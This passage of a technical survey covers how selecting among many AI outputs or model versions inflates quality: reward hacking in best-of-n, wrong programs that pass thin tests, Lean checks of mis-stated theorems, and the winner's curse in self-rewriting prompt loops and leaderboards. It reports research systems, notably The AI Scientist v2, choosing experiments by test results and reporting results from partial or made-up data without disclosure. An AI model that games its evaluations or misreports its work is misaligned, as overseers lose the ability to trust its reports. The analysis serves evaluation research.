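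Their remedy limits how much more likely any output can become, however many the system draws. It never picks outputs that score below a cut-off, and it picks those above with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. In the earlier example, where 1% of outputs are worthless but score highest, limiting each output to ten times its original probability would keep worthless picks to at most 10%, compared with 92% for ordinary best-of-256.

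Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics problems with a budget of 8,192 draws. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.61% compared with no selection, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.87%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained slightly more, 13.12% against 12.44%. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers used the best setting of its extra parameter but did not look for the best n for best-of-n.

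Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative because it can reject good answers along with bad ones. They instead subtract a penalty from the score of each unusual answer. To measure how unusual an answer is, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then use its prediction error on the new answer.

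In one example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, Raymond does half that amount, and David does a quarter of Sarah's amount. Of 1,000 answers, the reward model scored highest a long, orderly solution that halved David's load instead of Sarah's to find Raymond's. The penalty moved that solution from first place to 996th.

The researchers tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 draws. The table gives accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512:

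| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although the network had trained only on school mathematics. But on the two harder tests, picking the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model at all. The penalty also favours answers in the required format, so some of the gain may come from recognising layout rather than sound reasoning. The method requires training an extra network, doing some extra computation for every candidate, and choosing a penalty strength, though a fairly wide range of strengths worked well.

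A developer who can choose n well may not need pessimism. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by win rate, which is how often the picked output beats a fresh single draw. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure. They also note that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, well-tuned best-of-n mostly gave better results than the pessimistic method or needed fewer draws. Too large an n still causes a decline, so they propose a simpler form of regularisation that provably prevents it.

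A pessimistic method can also reject an outstanding answer, since such an answer is unusual too. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore adjusts the amount of pessimism for each prompt. The method behaves like ordinary best-of-n when extreme scores are rare and becomes more cautious when they are common. The paper reports better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But the method makes this adjustment from the reward model's scores alone, and the spread of the scores can't show whether the highest-scoring answers are actually good.

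## Code is resampled until it passes the tests

Programmers can check a model's code by running it, which a reward model cannot do. Unit tests accept or reject each program, so a programmer can keep generating programs until one passes. Brown and colleagues tried this in 2024 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt at each.

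"Solved" here means that at least one attempt passed the project's tests. The same tests picked the program and graded it, so a wrong program that passed, like the leap-year function from the opening section that fails for 2100, would have counted as a success. To find out how many accepted programs are correct, we need to know how often the model writes a correct program and how often a wrong one passes the tests.

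### The chance of submitting a correct program

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let a be the probability that a single sample is correct and the tests accept it, and let s be the probability that the tests accept it, correct or not. Suppose the programmer draws up to n samples and submits the first one that passes. If the draws are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − s)^n, so something passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Whichever draw it was, a program that has passed is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

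P(submitted program is correct) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Drawing all n samples and submitting one of the passing samples at random gives the same result. If none pass, the programmer submits nothing, which the formula counts as a failure.

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches a/s, the share of passing programs that are correct. Drawing more samples cannot raise the chance of success above that share.

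Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, all the correct ones pass, and 10% of the wrong ones pass too. Then a = 0.1, s = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the ceiling is 0.1/0.19, or 53%.

| Samples (n) | At least one is correct | Something passes | Submitted program is correct | Submitted program is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 19% | 34% | 18% | 16% |
| 5 | 41% | 65% | 34% | 31% |
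| 10 | 65% | 88% | 46% | 42% |
| 50 | 99% | over 99.9% | 53% | 47% |

After ten samples the programmer has a passing program 88% of the time, but the submitted program is correct only 46% of the time. After 50 samples, at least one program is almost certainly correct, yet the programmer submits a wrong one nearly half the time. With two samples, the submitted program is correct 18% of the time, close to the 19% that perfect tests would give. Iyengar proves that the shortfall from perfect tests is never more than the number of samples times the share of wrong programs that pass. If that share is one in a thousand, the shortfall after ten samples is at most one percentage point.

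The ceiling can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio. A correct program is ten times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so passing raises the odds that a program is correct from 1:9 to 10:9. The discarded programs don't change these odds if the programmer already knows the rates, because one program's failure is no evidence against a different program. This differs from regenerating until a chatbot says "yes", where the discarded noes are evidence about the same claim.

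The formula applies to one task at a time, so for a mixture of tasks we have to calculate the result for each and then average. Tasks can differ greatly in how often wrong programs pass. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, using each problem's public tests as the verifier and its full set of tests to judge whether a program was correct. On most problems no wrong program passed the public tests, but on a few many did. The formula also doesn't account for a model writing nearly the same program repeatedly, in which case extra samples add less than it predicts.

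### Weaker models and lax tests

Counting the wrong programs that pass requires a better measure of correctness than the tests used to select them. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks that each have original tests and an extended version with many more. They used the original tests as the verifier and treated the extended ones as the truth, so a false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

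One task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote one that also rounds each number down to a whole number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For a task that involves sorting number words such as "three" and "one", Code Llama 7B wrote a function that drops repeated words. Other programs gave the right answers but were too slow on large inputs. A few of the failures are debatable. One program reported an error when given an empty list, but the extended tests required it to return an empty list. Task descriptions often leave such cases unclear.

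The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong, and this relationship was nearly linear across several model families. It came largely from tasks with poor tests, but these were not rare. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

This limits what resampling can do for a weak model. The model in the table above has a ceiling of 53%, so even with unlimited samples it could never match a stronger model that would write a correct program 60% of the time on its first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models had ceilings below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested. Brown and colleagues had reported that weaker models overtook GPT-4o through repeated sampling. They measured this on other tasks, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they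 could not have detected this kind of ceiling on coding tasks with their method. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would not have seen the gaps in their own results if they had used the original tests both to pick programs and to grade them.

The extended tests may miss some errors too, in which case the true ceilings are even lower. They can also reject correct programs. The researchers dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests, from every model, failed the extended ones. These failures came mainly from a fault in how the checker handled large numbers.

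### Two rates that move in opposite directions

Researchers use "false positive rate" for two quantities. One is the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is 1 − a/s, or 47% in the worked example. The other is the share of wrong programs that pass, which is 10% in the same example.

Stroebl and colleagues' main result concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar reanalysed their HumanEval data and found that the share of wrong programs that pass rises as models improve, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between this share and single-attempt accuracy was 0.97, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models, and on CodeContests, three models ranked in the same order on both measures.

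Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier finding, but it is a finding about the other rate. Both can be true because a strong model writes so few wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, all correct programs pass, and the two models' wrong programs pass 1.5% and 31% of the time:

| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
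| Correct, and pass | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong, but pass | about 14 | 31 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The last row shows that a passing program is more trustworthy if the strong model wrote it. The row above it shows that the tests are nonetheless much worse at catching the strong model's mistakes.

One likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs are often badly broken and fail the first test, while a strong model's tend to be nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs. Another is that a strong model may go wrong mainly on tasks with ambiguous descriptions or thin tests. In either case, a developer who switches to a better model can't assume the tests are as reliable as before, and Iyengar recommends measuring their reliability again.

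The problem has a simpler remedy when the verifier gives a score, because the cut-off for passing can be adjusted, whereas unit tests have no such cut-off. Iyengar turned 19 reward models into pass/fail checks with a fixed cut-off, and 16 of them passed the wrong answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than those of an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the cut-offs so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong.

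### When a wrong program does harm

So far a wrong program has counted the same as no program. In practice it can be much worse, because a hidden bug may delete data or open a security hole, while a programmer with no passing program knows to write one by hand. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They then calculated how many attempts at HumanEval tasks would give the highest total, without subtracting anything for the attempts.

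At a cost of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. At a high enough cost, the best limit was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model. The models differed more at low costs. False positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B. They rose slowly for the Code Llama models, so the best limit for those models was much higher. The researchers could not explain the difference.

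The existence of a best limit is surprising at first, because the formula for a single task gives no reason to stop. If a wrong program costs c, the expected value is

(1 − (1 − s)^n) × (a/s − c × (1 − a/s))

The second factor does not depend on n. In the first worked example, it is positive when c is below 1.11 and negative when c is above 1.11, so the programmer should either keep resampling until something passes or never start.

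A best limit between these extremes arises because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that are still unsolved after several failures are mostly hard ones, on which a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with rates based on Llama 3.1 8B. In their illustration, 58% of tasks are easy and the model gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and the model gets them right 13% of the time. All correct programs pass, and so do a quarter of the wrong ones. These rates give the following results:

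| Attempts allowed | Submits a correct program | Submits a wrong program | Net value at cost 1 | Net value at cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | −0.41 |

If the cost is 1, the programmer should stop after two attempts, and if it is 4, after one. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 16% are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. A reviewer should therefore trust a program that passed on the first attempt more than one that passed on the tenth, even though both passed the same tests. To do this, the reviewer needs to know how many attempts there were.

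### Stricter tests

With more tests, a program that passes is more likely to be correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes adding automatically generated tests to 257 programming problems, which cut the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. If a model is right 10% of the time and all its correct programs pass, this would raise the chance that a passing program is correct from 57% to 84%.

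Adding a test can never let more wrong programs through, but a faulty test can reject correct ones, which lowers the ceiling if any wrong programs still pass. In the first worked example, tests that rejected half of the correct programs would lower the ceiling from 53% to 36%. Stroebl and colleagues regard such rejections as a minor problem, since the programmer can just draw again. That is right only if no wrong program ever passes, because the ceiling is then 100% however many correct programs the tests reject.

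Faulty tests are common. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 CodeContests problems on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and on 35 of the problems at least one of these solutions failed. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of issues had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same program on different runs. Resampling makes it more likely that some program passes a flaky test by chance, although removing the issues with flaky tests barely changed the overall results.

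A benchmark's designers can easily mistake such faults for failures by the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive defunct software, reports 28 defects in its own verifier. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. One set of checks was meant to test whether agents could write a real numerical solver, but a submission could pass without one. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but the researchers had to read the code to find out.

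False positives can be rare when the tests are good and the task is narrow. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), models repaired programs that contained a bug. Experts examined 216 repairs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and rejected only four, or 1.85%. The researchers suggest that the rate is low because each repair starts from a program that is already nearly correct. This rate isn't comparable with the 2.11% above, which is a share of wrong programs rather than passing ones.

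All of these tests came with the task or were added by the researchers. A programmer with a new problem often has no tests and may ask a model to write them. The tests can then contain the same mistake as the program. Suppose the request wrongly says that every year divisible by four is a leap year. A model that accepts this will write programs that treat 2100 as a leap year, and may also write a test that requires it. Resampling until that test passes rejects correct programs and keeps wrong ones. *Verification Trap* (2026) includes conditions in which the model that writes the tests receives the same false premise as the model that writes the programs. In other conditions, it receives the original task without the premise. As a precaution, a programmer can likewise have the tests written from the original specification instead of a summary that may contain the mistake.

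### Proof checkers

The rarer correct outputs are, the stricter the verifier has to be. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong proofs, it accepts about 100 wrong proofs for every correct one, so at most about 1% of accepted proofs are correct. To raise that limit to 99%, the verifier must accept no more than about one in a million wrong proofs.

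A formal proof checker accepts almost no incorrect proofs. In a language such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and the proof as computer code, and a small program checks every step. With no false positives, a equals s, the ceiling is 100%, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − a)^n. In the example, 30,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of a correct proof.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much this matters. The problem, which had been open for about 90 years, asks whether the smooth flow of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can, and published a written proof and a version in Lean. Quanta Magazine reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, and that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Willison's post of the same title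 (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and that translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17.

Lean therefore checked the result at the end rather than sifting through thousands of finished candidates, but the check protects against the same danger. Ten thousand agents working for days can produce many plausible but wrong arguments, and a human referee might well accept one. If a proof has passed a sound checker, the size of the search is no reason to doubt it.

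OpenAI had also set its agents to work on all the other open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and on a few others. The proof therefore does not show how often the system solves such problems.

### Checking the statement

A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid for the theorem as written in code, which may not be the one its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so the coded statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

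That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the search would fail. Writing down a true statement that is much easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous. Every valid proof of the easy statement would pass, and drawing more samples could not reveal the error, because the checker would compare each of them with the same wrong statement.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot the problem in a short statement by reading it, but other statements depend on many definitions. The Xena blog cites a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement rests on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works, since an error in a definition would probably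 have made the theorem false.

A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code by Xena's count. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume the check covered the conjecture.

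The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem by its own route, but readers can't rely on it to confirm each step of the written proof, which is the one most mathematicians will read. Hansen also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from working out what one particular theorem is supposed to say.

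The checker can also have bugs. Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept an invalid proof, and may have others. A mathematician working by hand would be unlikely to hit such a bug, but a system that generates millions of attempts and keeps whatever passes is much more likely to, so a second, independently written checker is most useful for the largest searches.

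## Keeping the best-scoring candidate and reporting its score

The earlier sections dealt with choosing between finished outputs, such as replies, programs or proofs. Developers also choose between things that produce outputs, such as versions of a model or wordings of its instructions. They score each candidate on a set of test questions, keep the highest-scoring one, and often report that same score as its performance.

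Choosing a version of a model differs from choosing an output. A program that passed its tests is already complete, and a reviewer can read it to look for bugs. A model version will be used on new questions, so its test score is a forecast, and any luck in the score will not carry over. But a picked output can misrepresent the model, which may usually produce something different. If a developer tests ten versions and releases the best one, users get that version, and any single output from it is a fair sample of what it produces. The nine discarded versions matter only because they affect how far people should trust the winner's score.

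### Luck in the winning score

Suppose four prompts would each get half of all possible questions right, and a developer tests each prompt on a separate set of 25 questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured percentage and the true one, is √(0.5 × 0.5/25) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. The prompts are equally good, but their scores will differ by chance, and the developer will keep the one with the highest score.

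The largest of n independent, normally distributed errors is on average κ standard errors above zero, where κ depends only on n. The value of κ is 0.56 for n = 2, 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.25 for n = 50. The best of the four prompts will therefore score about 60% on average, and the best of 16 such prompts about 68%, although each prompt's true accuracy is 50%.

Candidates usually differ in quality as well, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and e the standard deviation of the errors. The scores then have a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²), and the winner scores κσ above the average candidate. As in the earlier example with normal errors, a fixed share of that lead is real on average, in this case s²/σ². The rest is luck:

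overstatement = κσ × (1 − s²/σ²) = κe²/σ

The best-scoring candidate's score tends to overstate its quality, an effect called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the formula for this effect in AI systems that revise themselves. It also points out that the real part of the winner's lead matches the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

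If the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of five points, the formula gives these averages, in percentage points:

| Candidates | Questions for each | Winner's lead over the average score | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 11.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 16 | 25 | 19.7 | 3.9 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 400 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 400 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Testing more candidates increases the real lead and the overstatement in the same proportion, while using more questions increases the real lead and reduces the overstatement. The winner's curse is therefore a reason not to report the score that picked the winner, but not a reason to test fewer candidates.

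If all the candidates answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score together and doesn't affect which candidate wins. In that case, e should include only the luck that differs between candidates.

Even with one candidate, a developer can overstate an improvement by keeping the candidate only if it beats the current version. Suppose a new prompt is really ten points worse than the current one, and the comparison has a standard error of ten points. The new prompt will look better about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear five points better on average.

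### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in systems that improve themselves by this kind of trial and error. In most of their runs, a small open model from the Qwen family started with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." It looked at four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The system scored each version on a set of selection items and kept the best if it beat the current instruction. It repeated this process for 20 generations, using the same selection items each time.

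The researchers also scored instructions on 600 *held-out items*, which they had not used to choose between instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

In exploratory runs, the researchers scored every rewrite on the held-out items. The first rewrite was often an improvement, especially on TREC, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace. When the researchers used 16 items to pick the best rewrite of each generation, its real lead over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task.

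The formula predicted these percentages fairly well, with an average error of about six percentage points across test sizes from 8 to 256 items, but its inputs came from the same runs. A harder test used estimates from a separate pilot to predict the overstatement for instructions that the system accepted in the first generation. With 16 selection items, the predicted overstatement was 9.0 points and the actual average was 9.1. With 64 items, the prediction was 3.8 and the actual average was 3.2, and with 256 they were 1.3 and 0.1. The errors were larger for some models and tasks. For the smallest model with 16 items, the prediction was 5.9 points on TREC and 7.0 on Banking77, while the actual averages were 1.9 and 12.9. Each of these averages is based on only four to six accepted instructions.

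Hu and Tang then pre-registered their main study, which means they fixed the hypotheses and the design in writing before the first run. They used four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each method of accepting rewrites. Only the hypothesis about the scores' exaggeration held up well:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The final score exaggerates held-out accuracy less with 256 selection items than with 16 | The gap shrank by about 15 points in three settings, and by 10.5 in the fourth, just short of statistical significance |
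| Real gains are larger with 256 items than with 16 | True for both models on TREC (by 10.5 and 6.4 points), but not shown on GSM8K |
| With 16 items, the system makes itself worse on Banking77 | Not shown: accuracy fell by 0.6 points on average, and four of eight runs lost accuracy |
| With 16 items, a rule that allows for luck beats keeping the best scorer | Not shown: it ended 2.1 points lower on average |
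| With 16 items, confirming the winner on a second set of items beats keeping the best scorer | Not shown: it ended 1.6 points lower on average |

In runs that simply kept the best-scoring candidate, the final score on the selection items exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the score rose by 12.5 points, which would have looked like steady progress in the system's own logs, but held-out accuracy barely changed.

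The more careful acceptance rules did no better, even though both target the winner's curse directly. One reason is that a small test can't separate luck from real improvement, so a strict rule rejects good rewrites too. Hu and Tang also tried a standard significance test. With 16 items, it accepted only three rewrites in 16 runs on TREC, and the two models' final instructions were 7.4 and 12.3 points less accurate than under the simple rule. Confirming the winner on a second set has a similar drawback, because the system has to split its 16 items into eight for choosing and eight for confirming.

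The simple rule may also be stricter than it looks, because once an instruction is accepted with a lucky score, every later rewrite has to beat that score on the same items. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would explain why, with 16 items, instructions that replaced an earlier winner overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, when the model for fresh items gives 9.7. Lock-in may also cause the rule to reject some real improvements, though the researchers did not isolate its effect.

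Reported gains still exceeded gains in held-out accuracy when the researchers restarted the process with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and an instruction that the model had already improved. Across the four runs planned for each task, the reported gains with 16 items averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and stayed level on Banking77. With 256 items, the reported gains averaged 5.4 points on TREC and 3.3 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8 points.

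Programmers also use ready-made tools to improve prompts, and these can have the same bias. GEPA, for example, has a model reflect on its failures and propose new instructions, then returns the program with the best score on a validation set. Within a budget of 1,000 scored answers and with 16 validation items, it reported these gains:

| Task | Gain on the validation items | Gain on held-out items |
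|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, the two figures differed by at most three points. But the larger set didn't make the returned programs better. Scoring a candidate on 16 items uses much less of a fixed budget than scoring it on 256, so GEPA could make about ten times as many attempts at improvement with the smaller set. The small set was therefore adequate for finding a good instruction, though its scores were a misleading measure of that instruction's quality. GEPA's developers measured their published gains on separate test sets, so this bias doesn't affect those results.

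All these experiments used instructions for fairly small models and tasks with clear right answers. Hu and Tang did not test agents, but they expect a larger winner's curse where a candidate's results vary from run to run, as agents' results do, because this variation adds noise to the scores.

### Scoring the start and the finish on unused items

A system can choose an instruction with a small test and still report a gain that selection hasn't inflated, if it scores the first and last instructions on items it never used for choosing. Hu and Tang tried this with 64 unused items in 151 runs that had used 16 items for choosing. Scoring the two instructions took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 used for choosing.

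The systems' self-reported gains were too high by 10.8 points on average. Rescoring removed this bias and reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error for a single run from 15.5 points to 5.7.

An error of 5.7 points is still large, since the real gain averaged only 6.2, but it is about what we would expect from 64 items. If exactly one of the two instructions gets the right answer on a fifth of the items, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points. Reducing it to two points would take about 500 items. Rescoring is therefore good at correcting an average over many runs, but a developer with a single run and 64 spare items can't reliably tell a gain of five points from none.

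Hu and Tang also tested a correction that needs no extra items. It uses the system's own logs to estimate how much of each winner's lead is real, and reduces the reported gain accordingly. This almost eliminated the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. For particular models and tasks, the average corrected gain ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. The method compares the rewrites within one generation, so it can't detect luck they all share.

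Rescoring on unused items corrects the score only if nobody then uses the new scores to choose a system. Suppose a developer rescores five equally good systems on 64 unused items each and publishes the best result. If each new score has a typical error of 5.7 points, the published gain will be about 6.6 points too high on average. The developer will need another set of unused items to correct it.

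### AI research systems that choose by test results

Some AI systems carry out a research project from the idea to the written paper, and choose which of their own experiments to build on or report. In machine learning, researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training set, compare methods on the validation set, and use the test set only once, to measure the method they have chosen, which makes the test items held-out items. If a system looks at the test results while it is still choosing, the test items are selection items, even if the paper calls them a test set.

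In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use a language model to judge which experiment is the most promising, and that model can see the test results. To find out whether the results influence its choice, the researchers gave the systems an invented task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not rely on remembered results.

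Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects per system, choosing experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They showed the five to the judge and recorded its choice. Then they reversed only the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. They showed the judge the five experiments again and recorded its new choice. They ran each condition ten times per project, which gave 200 choices per system in each condition. A judge that ignored the test results would choose the same experiments in both conditions, apart from random variation.

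| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory: original | Agent Laboratory: test results reversed | AI Scientist v2: original | AI Scientist v2: test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both judges used the test results, but the results influenced The AI Scientist v2 much more. Once the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, The AI Scientist v2 chose it about half the time.

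This is convincing evidence about how the judges choose, but it doesn't show how much real papers exaggerate. The reversed results were deliberately extreme, and a sensible person might also be suspicious of a method that did well in validation and badly in testing. The exaggeration is larger when the test set is smaller. Luo and colleagues' test set had 10,000 items, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of only 0.4 points, and picking the best of five equally good methods would overstate it by less than half a point. With 100 test items and 50 methods, the overstatement would be about nine points. Research systems can try many methods quickly, so they can easily produce overstatements that large if the test set is small.

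More seriously, some of the systems' papers did not disclose that the system had used only part of the data or made up its own. Luo and colleagues found this in a separate experiment, in which they randomly flipped a fifth of the labels in the data for ten runs of each system. No method should then have scored much above 80% on the full test set, but the AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two of its ten runs. It had used partial or made-up data in these and some other runs.

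A reader who has only the paper can't see the discarded experiments, so the researchers tested how much the logs and code would help. They assembled 200 projects for each of four kinds of flaw, half with the flaw and half without. They planted some of the flaws themselves. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each project had the flaw. Overall, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is no better than guessing, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

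The auditor's accuracy at detecting selection by test results rose from 53.5% with the paper alone to 70% with the logs and code. With the paper alone, it flagged 32% of the flawed projects and 25% of the sound ones. With the logs and code, it flagged 67% and 27%. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a project was flawed by about 1.3 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. If one project in ten has the flaw, a flag based on the logs and code raises the probability that a project is flawed to only about 22%. Such an auditor can help a journal decide which projects a person should examine, but a flag alone isn't grounds for rejecting a paper.

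Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for AI-generated research. These records can show how many experiments a system ran and why it chose one of them, which also matters when an AI analyst picks the analysis that fits a belief. They can't show choices that the system never recorded, and getting an unbiased score for the winner still requires unused data. The study covered only two systems from 2025, so its figures may not apply to newer ones.

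### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Companies can also select between versions of a model on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena rates each model using the votes that an earlier section cited as evidence of raters' preferences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies tested several unreleased versions under false names and published the rating of only the one they preferred. One company, identified in the preprint as Meta, tested 27 versions before making public one that ranked second. Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models.

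The preprint also reported simulated gains of about 100 rating points for a company testing ten versions and about 50 points for one testing 20. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions can't lower the expected best rating. The abstract and slides for the paper's NeurIPS 2025 conference presentation give neither figure, though the slides still include a simulation in which only one of two companies tests several versions.

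Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and that they had chosen this amount arbitrarily. By Arena's own analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and this bias disappears as new votes come in.

The winner's curse formula supports Arena's estimate of the part due to luck. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about six points if the votes split evenly and the opponents' ratings are well established. The best of 50 equally good versions would then be rated about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure. On the usual rating scale, a lead of 11 points means winning about 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

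For a company to gain 100 points by picking the best of ten versions, their ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about six, so the versions would have to differ greatly in how much voters like them. The winner's curse would then add only about one point, and nearly all of the 100-point gain would be real. The simulated gain therefore includes the benefit of finding a version that voters truly prefer, while Arena's estimate covers only the luck in the winner's score.

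With fewer votes, luck matters more. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. According to Arena, the copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,054. Arena objected that the difference could easily be chance, because the margins of error, about 20 to 27 points, overlap. That is correct, since the copies were identical and two ratings with such margins would differ by about 14 points on average. But a company that published the higher of the two would overstate its model's rating by about seven points on average.

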